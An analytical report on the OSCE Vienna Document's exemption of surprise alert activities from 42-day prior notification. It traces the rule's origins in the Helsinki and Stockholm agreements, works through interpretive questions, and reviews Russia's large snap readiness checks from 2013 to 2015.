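# Russian snap exercises and the exemption of no-notice alert activities from prior notification

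## How European states tell each other about military exercises

Whether an army is preparing for an exercise or an attack, columns leave their barracks, fuel and ammunition move forward, and headquarters set up in the field, so an observer across the border can't easily tell which is happening until quite late. Since 1975, European states, the United States and Canada have tried to reduce this uncertainty by giving one another written notice of their large exercises. The Vienna Document, which contains the current rules, requires 42 days' notice. It is a military transparency agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The rules exempt alert activities, which are exercises held without advance notice to the troops involved. This exemption has become important since 2013 because Russia has held many large surprise exercises, including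 one that began in February 2014 as its forces were taking control of Crimea.

In 1983 the Soviet side misread a NATO exercise as cover for an attack, according to the OSCE's *Counting weapons, building peace*. Anthony's survey of the events of 2014, *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe*, says that one of the main contributions of the European rules is to make such mistakes less likely.

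Advance notice gives neighbouring states a plan to check troop movements against, though training and preparations for an attack still look alike. For example, a state might announce six weeks ahead that 12,000 troops will train in a particular area and leave by a set date. If 12,000 arrive, the neighbours have somewhat less reason to worry. If 30,000 arrive, or the troops stay past the date, the neighbours know to ask why. When most large gatherings of troops are announced, an unannounced one is also easier to notice.

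### From Helsinki to Vienna

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a negotiation among 35 states on both sides of the Cold War, adopted the first rules on telling other states about military exercises in *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975). According to the OSCE's history of the measures, they responded to a fear that states could use their recurring large exercises to launch a surprise attack. The superpowers did not much want the rules. Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building* credits the neutral and non-aligned states, which resented being excluded from the two alliances' talks on cutting forces and insisted on more than declarations of principle.

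The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 required only that states announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. Giving notice of smaller manoeuvres and troop movements was voluntary, as was inviting observers, and no state had a right to inspect another's manoeuvres. On Soviet territory, the requirement applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders, as the U.S. Department of State notes in its introduction to the *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

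The Helsinki measures were meant to reduce suspicion through openness, and so make a war by miscalculation less likely. Critics replied that the suspicion might be justified, and that an attacker could announce an exercise, even invite observers to it, and use the resulting calm to prepare an attack. Darilek treats this as a problem the measures could not solve. In 1981 the Soviet Union exposed another weakness by staging large exercises near the Polish border to frighten reformers in Poland. Prior notice does little against intimidation of this kind, because a state that wants to frighten its neighbour is happy for the neighbour to know about the exercise.

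A CSCE meeting in Madrid, which ran from 1980 to 1983, ordered a further conference to negotiate stronger measures. These had to cover all of Europe, make a real military difference, commit governments politically and include a way to check compliance. The talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984. Within a week, the NATO states proposed a package with 45 days' notice, much lower thresholds and on-site inspection. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations, and the two sides spent most of the first eighteen months arguing over which kind of agreement to negotiate. The Soviet Union did not indicate that it would accept inspectors on its soil until late summer 1986. The delegates finished on 22 September, having stopped the conference clock on the 19th to avoid missing their deadline.

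The U.S. Department of State's summary of the result shows that the rules had become much stricter in eleven years. States now had to give each other 42 days' notice of any activity with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers if it involved more than 17,000 troops. They had to forecast their notifiable activities every year, and to announce any with more than 40,000 troops a year ahead and any with more than 75,000 two years ahead. Any state could demand an inspection from the ground, the air or both, and the host could not refuse.

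Inspection changed the scheme because, as Darilek explains, both complying and refusing carried risks for an attacker. Complying meant announcing the force and letting foreign officers inspect it, which would hamper the preparations and might expose them, while turning the officers away would warn the victim. Some critics at the time thought the thresholds were still too high and argued that a patient attacker could prepare within the calendar, sit through several inspections without revealing anything, and then strike. Others thought this was possible but that the risk of chance detection was too great for a sane planner to accept. Darilek broadly agrees with the second group, though he suspects that three inspections a year on any one country's territory may have been too few.

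Both camps assumed that a state would have to give early notice before assembling a large force. The constraint on an attacker depends on that requirement, so an attacker who can lawfully assemble a large force without early notice mostly avoids it.

The states carried the Stockholm rules over into the first Vienna Document in 1990 and, as the OSCE's *Key documents* page records, reissued it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. Because armies and their exercises were shrinking, successive editions reduced the size at which the rules apply, and the threshold for notice fell to 9,000 troops.

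### The rules of 2011

The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011) is the latest full edition. Its main rules for ordinary exercises on land are these:

| Rule | What it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | At least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces | Written notice to all participating states at least 42 days before the start |
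| Observation | At least 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces | An invitation to observers from all participating states |
| Annual calendar | Every notifiable activity planned for the coming year | A list to all participating states by 15 November |
| Constraining provisions | Above all, activities with more than 40,000 troops, 900 tanks, 2,000 armoured combat vehicles or 900 heavy artillery pieces | At most one of these in three calendar years, and none without a forecast; three or six smaller ones a year, depending on size |
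| Inspection | An area that another state names | Entry within 36 hours of the request; at most three inspections a year on one state's territory |
| Risk-reduction request | Unusual military activity that worries another state | An explanation within 48 hours |

An exercise has to reach only one of the figures to require notification. For armoured vehicles and artillery, the notification and observation thresholds are the same, so a state holding an exercise heavy in armour may have to admit observers as soon as it has to give notice, while an infantry exercise of 10,000 troops requires only a notice. Landings from the sea or by helicopter, and parachute assaults, have a lower threshold of 3,000 troops, presumably because they are most often used to open an attack. The notice must also cover the air forces taking part if they plan to fly 200 or more sorties with fixed-wing aircraft.

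The form for notices that the states agreed in Stockholm begins with the name and general purpose of the activity, the states involved, the level of command, and the start and end dates. It then gives the number of troops from each state and the numbers of tanks, artillery pieces, helicopters and expected sorties. A neighbour can compare these figures with what its own satellites and listening posts pick up.

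Observers are invited to an exercise that the host has announced, at a time the host knows well in advance. Inspectors come because another state has asked to see a particular area, whether or not the host has announced any activity there. Inspection is therefore better suited to checking on troops that appear without explanation. However, a state has to accept only three inspections each calendar year, so one that has received three by the summer can refuse any more until January, however many troops it moves in the autumn.

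A state worried about unusual activity already under way by another state's forces can fall back on the risk-reduction request in paragraph 16, which has no troop threshold. It asks the other state for an explanation and should receive one within 48 hours. If the explanation does not satisfy it, it can ask for a meeting with the other state, or for a joint session of the OSCE's two standing bodies in Vienna, the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation. The procedure does not oblige the other state to stop the activity.

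### Where the rules apply and what they count

These rules apply only in the zone of application, which covers all of Europe and the adjoining sea areas and airspace. In Russia, the zone ends at the Ural Mountains. The Stockholm mandate set that boundary, greatly extending the zone from the old 250-kilometre strip. Most of Russia's territory is still outside the zone, so an exercise held wholly in Siberia or on the Pacific coast needs no notice, whatever its size.

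Russia divides its territory and the forces on it into military districts. In 2013 and 2014 there were four: Western, Southern, Central and Eastern. The Western and Southern districts lie inside the zone of application, the Central district straddles the Urals, and the Eastern district lies entirely outside the zone.

The rules apply to activities "in the field", meaning those with troops and equipment on the ground. A staff exercise that officers conduct on computers does not count, however large the simulated war. The troops must belong to a division or to at least two brigades or regiments, and the thresholds apply to the largest number engaged at any one time, including support troops. The Stockholm text already applied the same thresholds to troops that a state brings into the zone, or moves within it, in order to concentrate them, so a state cannot avoid giving notice by declining to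 call the gathering an exercise.

The condition most open to interpretation is that an exercise must be a single activity under a "single operational command". Two exercises of 8,000 troops each, held in neighbouring training areas in the same week, count as one exercise of 16,000 if they share a commander, and so require 42 days' notice and observers. With separate commanders, they count as two exercises of 8,000 and require neither. Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*, points out that parts of a single multinational exercise often stay below the thresholds in this way, and that states arrange this deliberately. He is referring to cross-border exercises, which are held both by NATO members and by Russia and Belarus together. The drafters had assumed that an exercise would take place in one country, which would give the notice.

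For a long time few people minded, because hardly any states were holding exercises of 9,000 troops. Defence budgets had fallen and armies were training for expeditions abroad. Graef reports that most notifications under the Vienna Document since 2005 have been either voluntary or the result of an October 2012 decision. In that decision, the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation asked any state with no notifiable activity in a calendar year to announce one smaller activity instead. Attempts to lower the thresholds failed. *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) describes a committee resolution before the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly that called for lower thresholds. Governments also made numerous proposals in Vienna, but none found consensus. A small number of compulsory notices may therefore mean that exercises were small, or that planners had become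 good at dividing them.

### A political promise

The Vienna Document is a set of political commitments between governments, not a treaty, so a state that breaks it does not, for that reason alone, break international law. In practice, a government that thinks another has cheated can protest in Vienna and use the procedures described above, but it can do little else.

Although these commitments are political rather than legal, Anthony describes a high level of compliance over the years, and notes that even countries with their own means of watching other armies saw value in taking part. Legal force did not keep Russia in the companion agreement, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which set binding limits on tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. A government that has decided to stop cooperating can apparently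 leave a treaty about as easily as it can ignore a political commitment. The lack of legal force may matter more in disputes about meaning, because no court will ever rule on what "single operational command" covers, and a state can keep to an interpretation that suits it.

Changing the text is harder still, because all 57 states must consent. The German Federal Foreign Office, in *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), blames Russia for the failure of every attempt since 2016 to agree on a new edition. According to the Office, Russia suspended implementation of the existing document in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and ended it for good that March, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine had begun. The document still formally applies to all 57 states, including Russia, and many of the others continue to inspect one another under it, but it is inactive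 between Russia and the West. Graef wrote in March 2025 that no state had used the consultation procedure for unusual military activities since March 2022.

A revival does not seem close. Yulia Zhdanova, head of the Russian delegation to the Vienna arms control talks, questioned in a December 2026 interview with Sputnik whether the OSCE should have any role in a future arms control mechanism (*Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control*, 2026).

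## What the exemption for alert activities says and why it exists

States must give notice of snap exercises. A state that turns out 20,000 soldiers without warning, for example, must give the other 56 OSCE states written notice when the soldiers start. The alert exemption removes only the requirement to give 42 days' notice and, for the first 72 hours, the requirement to host foreign observers. People often write that no notice is required, which is an easy mistake to make because even careful summaries shorten the rule. *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact* (Blackwill and Legro, 1989) lists alerts as exempt from the 42 days' notice but omits the notice still due on the day.

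### Paragraphs 41, 41.1 and 58

Paragraph 41 of the OSCE's Vienna Document 2011 applies to "notifiable military activities", so it covers only activities that reach the notification threshold. A surprise alert of 6,000 infantry with few heavy weapons is below that threshold and requires no notice at all.

The exemption covers troop movements as well as exercises. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, reproduced by the U.S. Department of State, it comes after the full list of notifiable activities, which includes landings and transfers of troops, and the Vienna Document keeps that arrangement. A state can therefore use the exemption for a sudden movement of troops towards a frontier.

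The exemption covers only activities carried out "without advance notice to the troops involved". The state does not have to notify these activities 42 days ahead, but paragraph 41.1 requires it to do so "at the time the troops involved commence such activities".

States could disagree about when troops commence an alert activity. Suppose the alarm sounds in the barracks at 05:00, the soldiers draw weapons and load vehicles, and the first columns drive out at noon. The rules cover activities "in the field", which suggests that the activity starts at noon. But answering the alarm is the first thing an alert tests, which suggests 05:00. The seven-hour difference would hardly matter if a neighbouring state had received the plan six weeks earlier, but it matters a good deal when its duty officer sees a tank division start its engines and has no notice to compare it with.

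An alert can also grow past the 9,000-soldier threshold after it starts. If the staff who ordered it know on Monday that 5,000 soldiers will turn out that day and another 8,000 will join them on Tuesday, the state should give notice on Monday, because the threshold applies to the peak number. The state owes no notice before Tuesday if a commander decides only then to enlarge a small alert.

The notice has the same contents as an ordinary one, including the end date. Other states can tell from that date whether to expect an invitation.

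Under paragraph 58, a state need not invite observers to an alert activity unless it lasts more than 72 hours. After that, the activity is open to observers for as long as it stays at or above the observation threshold, and the host should follow the normal observation procedures as closely as practical. An alert of 20,000 troops therefore requires observers from the fourth day. An alert of 10,000 infantry without much armour or artillery is below the threshold, so it does not require observers however long it lasts.

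Paragraph 58 doesn't specify when the host must send the invitation. A state that plans a 100-hour alert knows from the start that it will exceed the 72-hour limit, but it could argue that the duty to invite observers begins only once the limit has passed. In 2001 the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the American armed forces, issued guidance on the 1999 edition of the Vienna Document, which has identical wording on alerts. They wanted any invitation to observers to go out with the notification, which gives foreign officers three days to travel. If the host waits until the 73rd hour, many of them will not arrive before the alert ends.

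### Who has to be surprised

The exemption depends on whether the troops had advance notice, not on when their government decided to hold the activity. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 worked differently. As Blackwill and Legro summarise its rules, a state that arranged a manoeuvre too late to give 21 days' notice had to announce it at the earliest opportunity before it began. A government that had been planning for months could not honestly rely on that clause. Under the Stockholm and Vienna rules, a government can plan an alert for a year and announce it on the morning it starts.

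As an odd side effect of the change, a state that decides on a large exercise three weeks ahead and tells its soldiers straight away breaks the rules. It has missed the 42-day deadline, and it could have used the exemption only if it hadn't told the soldiers in advance.

The easiest of the doubtful cases is an alert that headquarters planned long in advance. If a general staff chooses in January the date of an alert in June but tells no unit, the alert qualifies for the exemption because the soldiers taking part had no notice. The Joint Chiefs' guidance fits this reading, since it leaves alert activities out of the annual calendar even when they are preplanned. That would make little sense if planning alone disqualified an alert.

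It is less clear whether the exemption applies when the brigade commanders have known for a week and their soldiers have not. States count everyone in the participating formations towards the 9,000-troop threshold, including brigade commanders. On a strict reading, some of the troops involved therefore had advance notice, and the state should have given 42 days' notice. On a more lenient reading, the drafters meant the mass of soldiers, since somebody has to know about any large alert beforehand, at least to keep the live ammunition locked up.

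Two months after the Stockholm talks ended, Robert Barry, who had led the U.S. delegation, paraphrased the exemption, describing alerts as exercises or movements "called without advance notice to participating troops". His written answer is printed in *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986), the record of a hearing before the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a U.S. body that monitors the Helsinki commitments. His wording does not settle whether an alert is still exempt if the commander is told beforehand, since commanders participate too. The purpose of an alert, which is to measure a brigade's normal condition, is a better guide. A week's warning defeats that purpose because the commander can have every broken lorry repaired, but a commander told an hour ahead for safety reasons can change very little.

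A state will often have warned some units and not others, because railway troops, fuel depots and air traffic controllers may need time to prepare if 20,000 soldiers are to move at once. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000, mostly in transport and supply, had two weeks' notice. Hardly any large alert could qualify for the exemption if this disqualified the whole activity, but ignoring it would let a state warn every unit except one battalion and still claim surprise.

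The drafters set no proportion between these extremes. A sensible compromise would set the 42 days' notice requirement by whether the warned units alone reach a threshold, so 10,000 warned troops would require notice but 4,000 would not. However, the Vienna Document treats an exercise under one command as a single activity and has no procedure for separating the troops who were warned from those who were not.

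An alert may also lead into an exercise that was planned in advance. Suppose 15,000 troops are called out by surprise, reach a training area two days later and join a ten-day manoeuvre that has been in their training schedule since the winter. Because the troops knew about the manoeuvre, the state had to notify its neighbours of it 42 days ahead, even though the journey was a surprise. Now suppose the movements look the same to the neighbours, but only the general staff knew about the manoeuvre and the soldiers learn of it when they arrive. The whole twelve days then fit the wording of paragraph 41, and the host has to allow observers only after the first 72 hours.

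Outsiders will usually struggle to establish whether the troops had advance notice, because in practice only the state claiming the exemption has the evidence. Satellite images can show when a brigade left its barracks, but not whether its commander knew beforehand. Inspectors may learn something by talking to soldiers, though probably not enough to prove what each unit had known.

### An alert of 70 hours and an alert of 100 hours

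To see how the deadlines fit together, suppose a state alerts 20,000 troops under one command at 06:00 on a Monday. The force exceeds both the notification and observation thresholds. The alert ends at 04:00 on Thursday if it lasts 70 hours, or at 10:00 on Friday if it lasts 100 hours.

A worried neighbour reads the notice and decides to request an inspection. The example allows four hours for this decision because Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the U.S. government could make one within a few hours. The neighbour also sends a risk-reduction request, which the other state must answer within 48 hours.

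| Time | Alert of 70 hours | Alert of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 06:00 (hour 0) | Troops start; written notice due to all participating states | The same; under the American practice, the invitation to observers goes out too |
| Monday 10:00 (hour 4) | Neighbour requests an inspection and an explanation | The same |
| Tuesday 22:00 (hour 40) | Latest time for the host to let inspectors into the country | The same |
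| Wednesday 10:00 (hour 52) | Explanation due | The same |
| Thursday 04:00 (hour 70) | Alert ends; the host has owed no invitation to observers | Alert continues |
| Thursday 06:00 (hour 72) | | Observation due from now on, if the force is still above the threshold |
| Friday 10:00 (hour 100) | | Alert ends |

For a planned exercise of the same size, the neighbour would have received written notice six weeks before that Monday, and its observers would have had time to arrange travel. In the alert, the neighbour can act only after the troops have started.

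Inspection is the fastest way to get foreign officers into the area. The host has up to 36 hours to admit them, though a host with nothing to hide can do so sooner. If the inspectors cross the border at the deadline and need eight hours to reach the area, they arrive at hour 48, on Wednesday morning, with 22 hours of the shorter alert left.

Barry described an inspection as a visit by four people for up to 48 hours. The inspectors could therefore stay until hour 96, long enough to see whether the troops from the shorter alert had gone home, which may be the most useful thing they could learn. If the host has used up its yearly quota of inspections, the neighbour has to rely on its satellites and any explanation that arrives on Wednesday.

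Observers contribute less, because they do not attend the 70-hour alert and can watch the 100-hour alert for at most 28 hours, provided that their invitations went out on Monday. A host can shorten even this without breaking the rule. If it sends 8,000 soldiers back to barracks on Wednesday night, the remaining 12,000 are below the troop threshold, and it does not have to invite anyone unless the tanks, armoured vehicles or artillery still in the field reach one of the other thresholds.

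The host might also end the alert after 70 hours, rest the troops and call a second one on Friday. Whether the second alert starts a new 72-hour period depends on whether the two count as a single activity. A common commander and plan would be good reasons to treat them as one, but the drafters did not say how long a pause must be before a new activity begins.

A host may also extend an alert after announcing its length. If it announces 70 hours and extends the alert to 100 on Wednesday evening, it had no reason to invite observers on Monday. The best it can do is correct the end date at once and send invitations with the correction. A state that wanted to keep observers away could announce 70 hours and then extend every time, but after two or three extensions the other states would presumably stop believing its end dates.

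People were already worried about the 36 hours in 1986, when the commission asked Barry how long Soviet troops would need to move into Budapest or Warsaw. Barry replied that, judging by Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1980 and 1981, preparing such a major move would take well over 36 hours. Barry thought inspection would help to deter such a move but would not prevent it. However, much of that margin is the time it takes to get troops out of barracks, supplied and on the road, and some of this may already have happened by the time a neighbour receives notice of an alert activity.

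### Why the negotiators included it

The wording goes back to paragraph 32 of the Stockholm Document, which is almost identical to paragraph 41 of the Vienna Document. The commission asked Barry, who had helped negotiate the Stockholm agreement, for details of the loopholes he had said it contained. In his reply, within two months of the agreement, he gave the exception for alert activities as an example and explained that the West had sought it "to permit the kind of readiness training required to protect against surprise attack".

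An alert is meant to show how quickly a unit can leave its barracks with the people and vehicles it has at the time. If the unit is told six weeks ahead, its commander can cancel leave, borrow spare parts and rehearse the route, so the test mostly shows what the unit can do with six weeks to prepare.

Armies have good reason to test readiness without warning. Blackwill and Legro describe three grades of readiness among Soviet divisions. Divisions in the highest grade had about 85 percent of their personnel and could go to war within hours. Those in the middle grade had between 50 and 75 percent and needed anything from several days to a month, and those in the lowest had as little as 15 percent and needed two months or more. Any army that grades its units this way has to check now and then whether the grades are accurate, and it learns little from inspecting units that knew about the inspection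 in advance.

Planned exercises could be very artificial. Blackwill and Legro cite a Soviet defector's account in which soldiers walked through an exercise before carrying it out with their weapons, and units had to appear at set places at set times. Such training can teach commanders to control a large force, but it doesn't show whether the force could turn out without warning.

NATO had a particular need for speed because its strategy of forward defence meant holding an attack close to West Germany's eastern border. Some of the troops assigned to that line, including Belgian and Dutch units, had to travel hundreds of kilometres to reach it. NATO planners worried about a short-warning attack, in which the Soviet Union would assemble its ready divisions under cover of an exercise and strike before NATO troops were in position. It therefore mattered a great deal whether a Dutch brigade needed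 twelve hours or thirty to get under way.

NATO governments had also long been wary of any rule that might slow them in a crisis. In the separate talks on cutting forces in Central Europe, NATO considered limiting how many divisions could be out of their garrisons at once. It shelved the idea because West German and NATO military authorities feared it would hamper reinforcement and the move to forward positions. Blackwill and Legro, drawing on John Borawski's history of the Stockholm talks, describe an American fear that governments would hesitate to respond to an ambiguous warning if responding meant breaking an agreement.

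The alert exemption removes part of that difficulty, though Barry mentioned only training. Since it covers movements and concentrations of troops as well as exercises, a government that fears an attack can send its army to the border and give notice the same day. Without the exemption, it would have to wait 42 days after giving notice or break its commitment.

One limit of the training argument is that the exemption was useful only for large alerts. The Stockholm threshold was 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and a Soviet or other Warsaw Pact division had between 11,500 and 12,500 troops. As Blackwill and Legro point out, division-level exercises could go ahead without any announcement. An army could test its battalions, brigades and often a whole division by surprise without needing the exemption. Today's threshold of 9,000 troops makes the exemption relevant to somewhat smaller alerts.

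Larger alerts also show whether several divisions can share the same roads and whether a headquarters can control them all when plans go wrong. American officers told Blackwill and Legro that exercises with several divisions came closer to the confusion of real combat. But larger surprise alerts also look more like the start of an invasion to neighbouring states, so the exemption covers the alerts that alarm them most.

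The exemption was mainly useful for troops already stationed near where they would fight, so NATO also had little use for it in its largest exercises. The annual exercise in which American divisions crossed the Atlantic to reinforce West Germany could hardly surprise anyone taking part, since some of its helicopters and vehicles had to go ahead by sea. Most NATO manoeuvres took place in September and October, including 34 of the 37 notified exercises in West Germany between 1980 and 1988, partly because tanks would do less damage to the fields after the harvest.

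The exemption had to apply to both alliances, so by requesting it for its own readiness training, the West gave the Soviet Union the same freedom. The negotiators knew how the other side had used exercises. Blackwill and Legro describe massing troops for an attack on the pretext of an exercise as a standard technique of deception, and they note that Warsaw Pact exercises served as cover for the concentration of forces around Czechoslovakia before the 1968 invasion. The bargain was reasonable if NATO gained more from realistic alerts than it lost in warning time. Barry evidently thought it did, but did not estimate the gain or the loss.

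Barry also did not explain why a state could not tell other governments in confidence while keeping its own soldiers unaware. Probably, a notice sent to what were then 34 foreign governments would not have stayed secret for 42 days. That argument is weaker against a shorter notice period, such as 24 hours, because a unit that hears a rumour the evening before can do much less to prepare.

### Whether the limits on large activities apply

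The constraining provisions in paragraphs 67 to 71, which limit how often states may hold large activities and require a forecast for the largest, apply to activities "subject to prior notification". States have never agreed on whether that phrase covers alert activities, which require notification but not in advance.

The argument for leaving alerts out of the constraining provisions begins with the ordinary meaning of "prior notification". A state may announce an alert as it starts, so the alert is not subject to *prior* notification. The document also has a broader term, "notifiable", which a footnote defines as "subject to notification", without the word "prior". Paragraphs 41 and 58 both describe alerts as notifiable activities, so the drafters could have used that term in the constraining provisions if they had wanted to limit alerts.

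The annual calendar supports the same reading. It also covers activities "subject to prior notification", and the Joint Chiefs' guidance leaves alerts out of it. The next chapter uses the same phrase, which very likely excludes alerts there too.

Those who think the limits do apply can reply that paragraph 41 makes an exception only to prior notification "to be made 42 days in advance", so it changes only the deadline. On this reading, an alert of 50,000 troops is still one of the activities listed in the chapter on prior notification, and "subject to prior notification" just means being on that list. The purpose of the limits supports this view, because a ceiling on very large activities achieves little if a state can avoid it by not telling its soldiers in advance.

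A forecast would not necessarily ruin the surprise either. A state could announce in November that it will hold one large alert the following year, without saying which week. Its soldiers would know to expect an alert at some point, as soldiers in most armies already do.

The delegations had thought about alerts. In March 1989, at the opening of the talks that produced the first Vienna Document, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria proposed a ceiling of 40,000 troops on military activities. According to Blackwill and Legro, the ceiling would also have covered alerts. The limits the states eventually adopted do not mention alerts. This suggests that the states chose not to cover them, although some delegations may have believed the wording already did.

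In assessing the 1989 proposal, Blackwill and Legro thought a ceiling would give Western leaders a clear line. If the other side crossed it, leaders who might otherwise delay would have evidence to persuade themselves and their voters to act. When alerts are exempt from the ceiling, a surprise gathering of 60,000 troops doesn't cross that line, so a hesitant government can continue to delay.

They also considered the objection that Western governments would feel bound by a ceiling in a crisis while Eastern governments would not. They found this objection weak because Western intelligence should be able to establish that the other side had broken the limit first. A defence ministry might be less confident of having that proof in time, and would probably prefer a rule that let it immediately call out as many troops as it needed.

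On the wording alone, the argument for leaving alerts outside the limits seems slightly stronger, chiefly because of the calendar. The limits are written in the same words as the calendar requirement, so the United States can't easily keep its own preplanned alerts off the calendar and then insist that another state's alerts count towards the limits. If alerts fall outside the limits, a state may call out 100,000 troops by surprise several times a year without exceeding any limit in the Vienna Document, as long as it sends the notice on the day and invites observers if the alert goes beyond 72 hours.

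## Russia's surprise readiness checks since 2013

Since 2013 Russia has announced at least three snap checks, or surprise inspections of combat readiness, that each involved about 150,000 troops or more. The president or the defence minister orders these checks. Most are much smaller, and some are too small to require notice under the Vienna Document. According to an analysis of Russian exercises that NATO published, Valery Gerasimov, Chief of the General Staff, reported that Russia had held 24 large snap checks and many more smaller ones by November 2017.

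### How a check runs

The General Staff receives the order and alerts the headquarters and units it has chosen. Soldiers draw weapons, load their vehicles and leave barracks while inspectors watch. Some units only have to show they can reach a higher level of readiness. Others travel by road, rail or air to a distant training range and finish with live firing. The inspectors then report to the minister, who reports to the president.

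Putin ordered the March 2013 check around the Black Sea while flying home from South Africa, according to *Russian army justifies its reforms* by the Warsaw think tank OSW (the Centre for Eastern Studies). Transport aircraft carried airborne troops and special forces towards the coast, and landing ships put to sea with marines on board. By the second day, about 20 warships and 30 support vessels were at sea. At least 7,100 soldiers took part in the live firing, with 250 fighting vehicles and 50 artillery pieces, and Putin came to watch the airborne troops. The check ended on its fourth day.

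In May Shoigu asked for changes to the summer training plan to reflect what the checks had found. OSW expected only minor changes, because the staffs had already planned that summer's big exercises in 2012.

Snap checks are separate from the large strategic exercise that ends each Russian training year. The General Staff plans this exercise long in advance and names it after a region: Zapad (west), Vostok (east), Tsentr (centre) or Kavkaz (Caucasus). The military districts take turns hosting it, so each district knows years ahead when its turn will come. NATO's analysis describes the exercise as a test of the host district, of the other districts' ability to support it, and of the General Staff's ability to direct them all.

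A snap check can lead straight into a strategic exercise. Russia held a check of the Eastern Military District from 11 to 18 September 2014, and Vostok 2014 started in the same district the next day, when many of the troops had already made the journey. This sequence lets the General Staff test the move and the fighting together, but it makes it hard for outside observers to tell where the surprise activity ends and the planned one begins.

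This made no difference under the Vienna Document in 2014, because the Eastern district is outside the zone of application. But Russia did much the same inside the zone in 2016, when it held a check of the Southern district from 25 to 31 August and began the Kavkaz 2016 exercise there on 5 September.

### Why Russia revived the practice

Sergei Shoigu became defence minister in November 2012, after his predecessor, Anatoly Serdyukov, lost the job over corruption scandals. The first large check began three months later, on 17 February 2013, with troops from the Central and Southern districts. Anthony calls it the largest of its kind in two decades. According to OSW, the Soviet army of the 1980s was the last to hold readiness tests on the scale of the checks that followed.

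The season was also unusual, because Russian soldiers normally spend the winter on basic training, and large exercises that combine the army, navy and air force take place in summer and early autumn. Staffs usually plan a live-firing exercise at least a year ahead, and participating units need two or three months to prepare.

Russian officials presented the checks as a test of the military reforms that began in 2008. Before the reforms, about 80 percent of army units were skeleton units, which had to wait months for reservists before they could fight. Defence Minister Anatoly Serdyukov abolished them and kept fewer, fully manned units, which were supposed to move within hours. A surprise alert tests whether they can. Putin said he also wanted to know whether the army had spent its modernisation money well.

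OSW thought domestic politics mattered more than any message to other countries. The army's reputation had suffered from the scandals, economic growth was slowing, and the ministry had to defend a rising budget. Russian media extensively covered only two of the eight largest checks up to the end of May 2013, which would be odd if the aim had been to impress foreigners. The aim later changed, at least in the view of the Russian military analyst Alexander Golts. In *Why Russia's War Games Should Scare Nobody* (2015), he took the March 2015 check to be a response to NATO manoeuvres and a show of force.

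### What the first checks exposed

Parts of the February 2013 check went badly. Four helicopters and two self-propelled howitzers failed to start, and two airborne fighting vehicles broke down on the march. The helicopters had come out of overhaul only the previous summer. Combat units coordinated poorly with the engineers, reconnaissance troops and supply units supporting them. Putin also complained about how headquarters controlled forces from different services.

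The checks also revealed an accounting problem. Units had been drawing money for fuel, ammunition and spare parts based on their authorised number of posts rather than their actual number of soldiers. Arkady Bakhin, the first deputy defence minister, announced that funding in future exercises would be based on actual headcount.

The failures are some evidence that the first check was a real surprise, because a commander with three months' warning would probably have repaired the helicopters. But the official accounts of the failures were not neutral. Gerasimov used the breakdowns to attack the arms industry, which was in a dispute with the ministry, and OSW reads much of the official criticism as a justification for reforms already under way.

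The July 2013 check in the Far East was a harder test because the Eastern district's brigades are thousands of kilometres apart. Almost half of the soldiers had joined their units only about a month before, according to *Some Military Dreams Never Come True* (Golts, 2013), and the army as a whole was about 20 percent short of troops. Units trained to deal with chemical weapons waited ten hours because civil airfields had too little fuel for their transport planes. Official statements omitted that delay, and Putin called the results more than satisfactory.

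How much the checks improved the army is harder to judge. OSW concluded in mid-2013 that the airborne troops, marines, special forces and the transport aircraft that carry them were ready for a short operation on the scale of the 2008 war in Georgia, without long and visible preparations. It was less sure about the rest of the land forces, which had participated less and done little live firing.

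In *Rehearsals for war*, an essay for the European Council on Foreign Relations, Golts later compared two real deployments. In 1999, when Chechen fighters entered Dagestan, Russia needed about three weeks to start deploying. In its operations against Ukraine, it moved 40,000 troops to the border within a few days of Putin's order. The checks may have contributed, but Golts rightly gives most of the credit to the abolition of the skeleton units, since a unit without soldiers can't deploy quickly however often it practises.

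Observers can also draw opposite lessons from the same check. In his master's thesis at a U.S. Army college, *Russia’s Snap Military Exercise in March of 2015*, Major Espen Stiberg thought the check showed that Russia could mobilise rapidly and shift substantial forces to meet any threat. Golts saw, in the Arctic part, a company of paratroopers flying in from central Russia to protect an enormous coastline. Both may be right, because moving quickly doesn't help much if there are few troops to move.

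### The main checks

The table uses the Russian Defence Ministry's figures where it gave them. A dash marks a figure that is missing or unclear.

| Dates | Forces | Announced troops | Days | Inside the zone of application? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–21 February 2013 | Central district, with Southern district and airborne units | 7,000 | 5 | Partly |
| 12–17 March 2013 | Eastern district | — | 6 | No |
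| 28–31 March 2013 | Southern district, Black Sea Fleet, airborne troops | 7,100 | 4 | Yes |
| 27–30 May 2013 | Western district, mainly air and air defence forces | 8,700 | 4 | Yes |
| 13–20 July 2013 | Eastern district, part of Central | 160,000 | 8 | Mostly outside |
| 30 October 2013 | Nuclear and air defence forces | — | 1 | Partly |
| 26 February–3 March 2014 | Western district, part of Central | 150,000 | 6 | Partly |
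| 21–28 June 2014 | Central district | 65,000 | 8 | Partly |
| 11–18 September 2014 | Eastern district | — | 8 | No |
| 5–10 December 2014 | Kaliningrad region | 9,000 | 6 | Yes |
| 16–21 March 2015 | Northern Fleet and Western district, later all districts | 38,000, later 80,000 | 6 | Partly |
| 25–28 May 2015 | Central district, air and air defence forces | 12,000 | 4 | Partly |
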